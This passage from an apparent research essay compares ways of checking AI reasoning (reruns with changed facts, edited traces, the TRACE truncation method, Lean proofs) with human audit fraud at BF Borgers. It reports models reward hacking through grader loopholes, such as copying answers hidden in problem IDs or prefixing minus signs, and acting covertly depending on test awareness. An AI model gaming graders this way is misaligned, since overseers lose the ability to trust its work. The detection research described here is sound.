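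A grader kept out of training provides a second opinion that never affects the reward. The panel of three stronger models that rejected most of the weak grader's new credits worked this way. It was useful because training had not selected for responses that it would score highly. But it graded the same responses with the same rubrics, so it could not check whether the work behind a response had been done.

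The protection also weakens if the developer keeps adjusting the model until this grader approves. If each unsound version has a 5% chance of getting past the grader, the chance that at least one gets past is over half by the fourteenth version. A developer therefore needs to limit how often it consults the grader, or replace the grader from time to time.

### Changing one fact and running the case again

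A developer can rerun a model on the same case with one fact changed, which nobody can do with an auditor. This check doesn't require the developer to trust anything the model wrote.

A checker can test both changes that should affect the model's conclusion and changes that should not. In the iron review, the checker could alter the largest trial so that it no longer has a control group. A model that weighs trial design should then become less confident in its conclusion. The checker could also delete the user's remark that iron works, which should make no difference. A model that ignores the first change and responds to the second is not following the review method, even if its trace reads well.

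The planted-cue experiments already work this way. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* uses a stricter version to label its examples. The team replaced the right answer they had hidden in the prompt with a wrong one and checked whether the model still solved the problem. Removing the hint would be a more lenient test, presumably because a model that copies a hint when it has one might still be able to solve the problem without it.

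The checker has to rerun the model many times, because its answers vary from run to run. Suppose the model recommends iron in 60% of runs with the user's remark and 40% without it. With 20 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points, so the 20-point gap could easily be noise. With 100 runs of each, the standard error falls to about 7 points, and the gap is hard to dismiss as noise. The checker also has to guess which fact to change, and will miss any influence that nobody thought of.

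### Editing a step

A checker can also edit the trace and let the model continue from there. If the trace rates the largest iron trial at low risk of bias, the checker can change "low" to "high" and see whether the conclusion changes. OpenAI and Apollo Research similarly inserted and removed a model's thoughts about being tested, and found that its covert actions changed.

An unchanged conclusion suggests that the model didn't use the rating to reach it. But the other trials may have been enough to support the conclusion, or the model may have corrected the new rating because it contradicted the paper. A changed conclusion shows that the written rating can influence the answer, but not that the model originally based its answer on the rating.

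This test takes a developer little compute, roughly one partial run per edit. An outside auditor may be unable to run it, because it requires access to the full trace and a way to make the model continue from an altered version.

### Cutting the trace short

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* tries to detect cheating that the trace doesn't mention. It starts from the idea that cheating usually takes less work than solving the problem. A cheating model should therefore be able to give a rewarded answer long before its written reasoning ends. The method, called TRACE, works as follows:

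1. Take a finished trace and cut it off at several points, such as after 20%, 40% and 60% of its length.
2. At each cut, force the model to answer immediately. For maths, the team drew five answers each time.
3. Record the average reward at each cut.
4. Plot the reward against the share of the trace used, and measure the area under the curve.
5. Flag the response if this area is larger than the average for the same model before training.

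Suppose the team cuts a trace at five equally spaced points, with the last at the end. An honest solution might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, while a shortcut earns 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The mean, which approximates the area, is 0.36 for the honest solution and 0.96 for the shortcut.

The team trained small models on maths and coding tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one maths task, the problem's ID number was the answer. In another, the reward accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. One model trained on the second task worked through a question about arranging books on a shelf, reached 115,200 and put a minus sign in front of it. A monitor reading the trace would find little wrong before the last line. TRACE could detect the trick because such models already gave negative numbers when forced to answer early.

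In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, the team combined responses to problems that included the hidden answer with responses to problems that did not. In maths, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off near 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored below 0.1. When only some of the maths training data contained a loophole, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

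TRACE can also help find an unknown loophole, unlike a test that works by removing a known one. The team sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished them. The model identified the answer hidden in the ID number. Grouping the responses by the text monitor's verdicts did not reveal it.

TRACE does less well on shortcuts that a model has not learned in training. Zhang and colleagues, who developed ConfLens, retested TRACE on a model of the same size. For maths shortcuts learned in training, TRACE scored about 0.90, nearly the same as ConfLens and well above GPT-4o reading the trace. But when the shortcut was the professor's suggestion in the prompt, TRACE scored 0.658, barely better than GPT-4o's 0.641.

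Both scores are poor. If half the traces in a test are shortcuts, a detector that flags every trace gets an F1 of 0.67. TRACE still ranked shortcuts above honest traces better than guessing would, scoring 0.702 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

TRACE is also slow. In maths, it took 3.82 seconds per example, compared with 0.18 for the text monitor and 0.35 for ConfLens. A developer could run it on a sample of traces, but perhaps not on every attempt in a large training run.

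The biggest obstacle to using TRACE for norm-based supervision is that it needs a way to score the early answers. There is usually no way to score a literature review, so a developer would have to use something like ConfLens, which measures only how committed the model is. TRACE also assumes that the model wasn't already cheating before training, and it works badly on questions that a model can answer without writing anything down. One small model learned to skip its reasoning altogether, so TRACE had no reasoning to cut short.

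Monitors that read the text are better at catching shortcuts that take some work. When the team replaced a hint of 12 with a sum such as 3 × 3 + 3, the model had to calculate the value in the trace, where the largest monitor could detect it. Using both methods should therefore catch more than either alone. The team warns against including the TRACE score in the reward because a model might learn to delay its answer until the end, but they did not test this.

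### Proofs that a computer can check

In formal mathematics, meeting the written form of the norm comes close to guaranteeing the substance. To use a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or a model must write both the statement and the proof in a formal language. A small program then checks every step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step is false, however confidently it is explained.

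The likelihood ratio is very large because invalid proofs almost never pass. The few that do pass because of a bug in the checker, or because they rely on an extra assumption or an unfinished step. Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, so a careful user can find most of these cases. Such a checker should also be much harder to game as a training reward than a model that scores prose, since the model being trained can try millions of times without finding wording that makes a bad proof valid.

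The checker can't establish whether the formal statement says what its author meant. Suppose someone who wants a program to sort a list writes the requirement as "the output is in ascending order." A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof assistant will confirm that it does. The author also needed to say that the output must contain the same items as the input.

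Definitions can cause the same problem. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that two different natural numbers can have a difference of zero, though most readers would take that statement to mean something else.

A small share of bad statements can do disproportionate harm, because a mistake often makes a statement easier to prove. Suppose 5 of 100 formal statements contain mistakes that make them trivial to prove. If a model proves all 5 and 20% of the 95 good ones, it produces 24 valid proofs, and 5 of them (21%) prove the wrong thing. Somebody who understands the subject has to read the statements and definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proofs. It also helps to test a statement on simple cases where the answer is obvious, such as sorting a list of two numbers.

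Very little of a professional norm can take this form. A developer could formally verify that a program calculates a dose correctly from a patient's weight, but the proof wouldn't show that anyone had weighed the patient. Other norms, such as "consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks", have no formal statement that doctors would agree on.

### Cheaper text and many more attempts

Hardly anyone has compared people and models directly on the same norm. Shin compares the 96.5-point gap between records and observations at the Adelaide hospital with models that, by default, never opened files individually, but these measure different things. Most of the comparison below is therefore inference.

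Models make compliant text much easier to produce. BF Borgers saved effort by copying, which left identical papers that a comparison could expose. A model could write a different, plausible record of an imaginary meeting for every client, so comparing files would no longer expose the fabrication. Models also make full reporting easier, so a supervisor can demand a note on every search and every excluded study without taking anyone away from a patient. Somebody still has to check those notes against the logs.

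The number of attempts raises the risk further, and the evidence for this is stronger. The PCAOB reviewed 19 of BF Borgers's audits across its 2019 and 2021 inspections. The maths models in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* trained on 24,379 problems, so even one attempt at each would give a model over a thousand times as many graded attempts as the firm had. Each attempt can also slightly change how the model behaves next time. The training experiments with weak graders show that models find and repeat what gets credit. A model can do this without understanding the grader, provided some of its attempts score better than others, while an accountant would need to understand the inspector.

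### Motive and liability

Investigators of human fraud can look for a motive, such as fees or fear of dismissal. A model trained against a grader can produce the same hollow work without any motive, so finding no bad intent doesn't show that the work is sound. But a model has no salary or reputation at stake in a particular case, and the developer can change the reward that caused the problem much more easily than anyone can change what an audit firm earns from its clients. Human incentives remain, because the developer may profit from a high pass rate and the customer may want a particular answer.

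Personal liability can deter people but not a model, which can't lose a licence or pay a fine. Borgers lost his right to practise before the SEC and agreed to pay $2 million. The law firm Debevoise (2024) notes that, according to the SEC, some of his clients broke reporting rules themselves by filing accounts without a proper audit, which gives companies a reason to choose auditors carefully. With AI, deterrence has to act on the developer or on whoever relies on the model's work, and it will probably be weaker if each can blame the other.

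But liability did not stop BF Borgers, and sanctions are hard to enforce on people. *Canadian Public Accountability Board and BF Borgers CPA PC* (2024) reports that CPAB, Canada's audit regulator, inspected two of the firm's files in 2023 and found 19 significant failings. CPAB barred the firm from taking new clients and required an outside reviewer on its Canadian audits. The firm took a new client anyway and finished two audits without an approved reviewer. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can enforce such rules through software, for example by refusing to release a report until a second system has checked it. This lowers the risk only if the developer wants to enforce the rule, and it doesn't apply to models that anyone can download and alter.

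### Shared errors and repeatable cases

A second human reviewer is useful partly because two people tend to make different mistakes. Two copies of one model may not. If each reviewer misses a fraction p of faults, and ρ measures how far their misses coincide (0 for independent misses, 1 for identical ones), the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 20%, two independent reviewers both miss 4% of faults. If ρ is 0.8, they both miss 16.8%, so the second reviewer adds little. Human professionals also share training and habits, like the accountants who kept applying the old lease thresholds, but copies of one model share nearly everything. Using a different developer's model as the reviewer should help, though perhaps less than expected if both models learned from similar text.

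Errors shared across copies also make a model easier to investigate. A fault found in one copy is probably present in all of them, and one correction can fix every copy. By contrast, when an audit firm's work turns out to be bad, each client needs its own new audit.

The largest advantage in checking AI is that a checker can repeat a case with one thing changed. Planted cues, TRACE and the reruns by Gunsilius and colleagues all depend on this, and they have exposed influences that the written reasoning left out. It probably doesn't cancel the danger from millions of graded attempts, because those happen automatically in training, whereas somebody has to decide to run the tests and act on the results. The PCAOB's report on BF Borgers was dated December 2022, but its first public version omitted the criticisms of the firm's quality control, including the partner with 147 audits, because US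 law gives a firm 12 months to fix such problems before they become public. The SEC did not bar the firm until May 2024.
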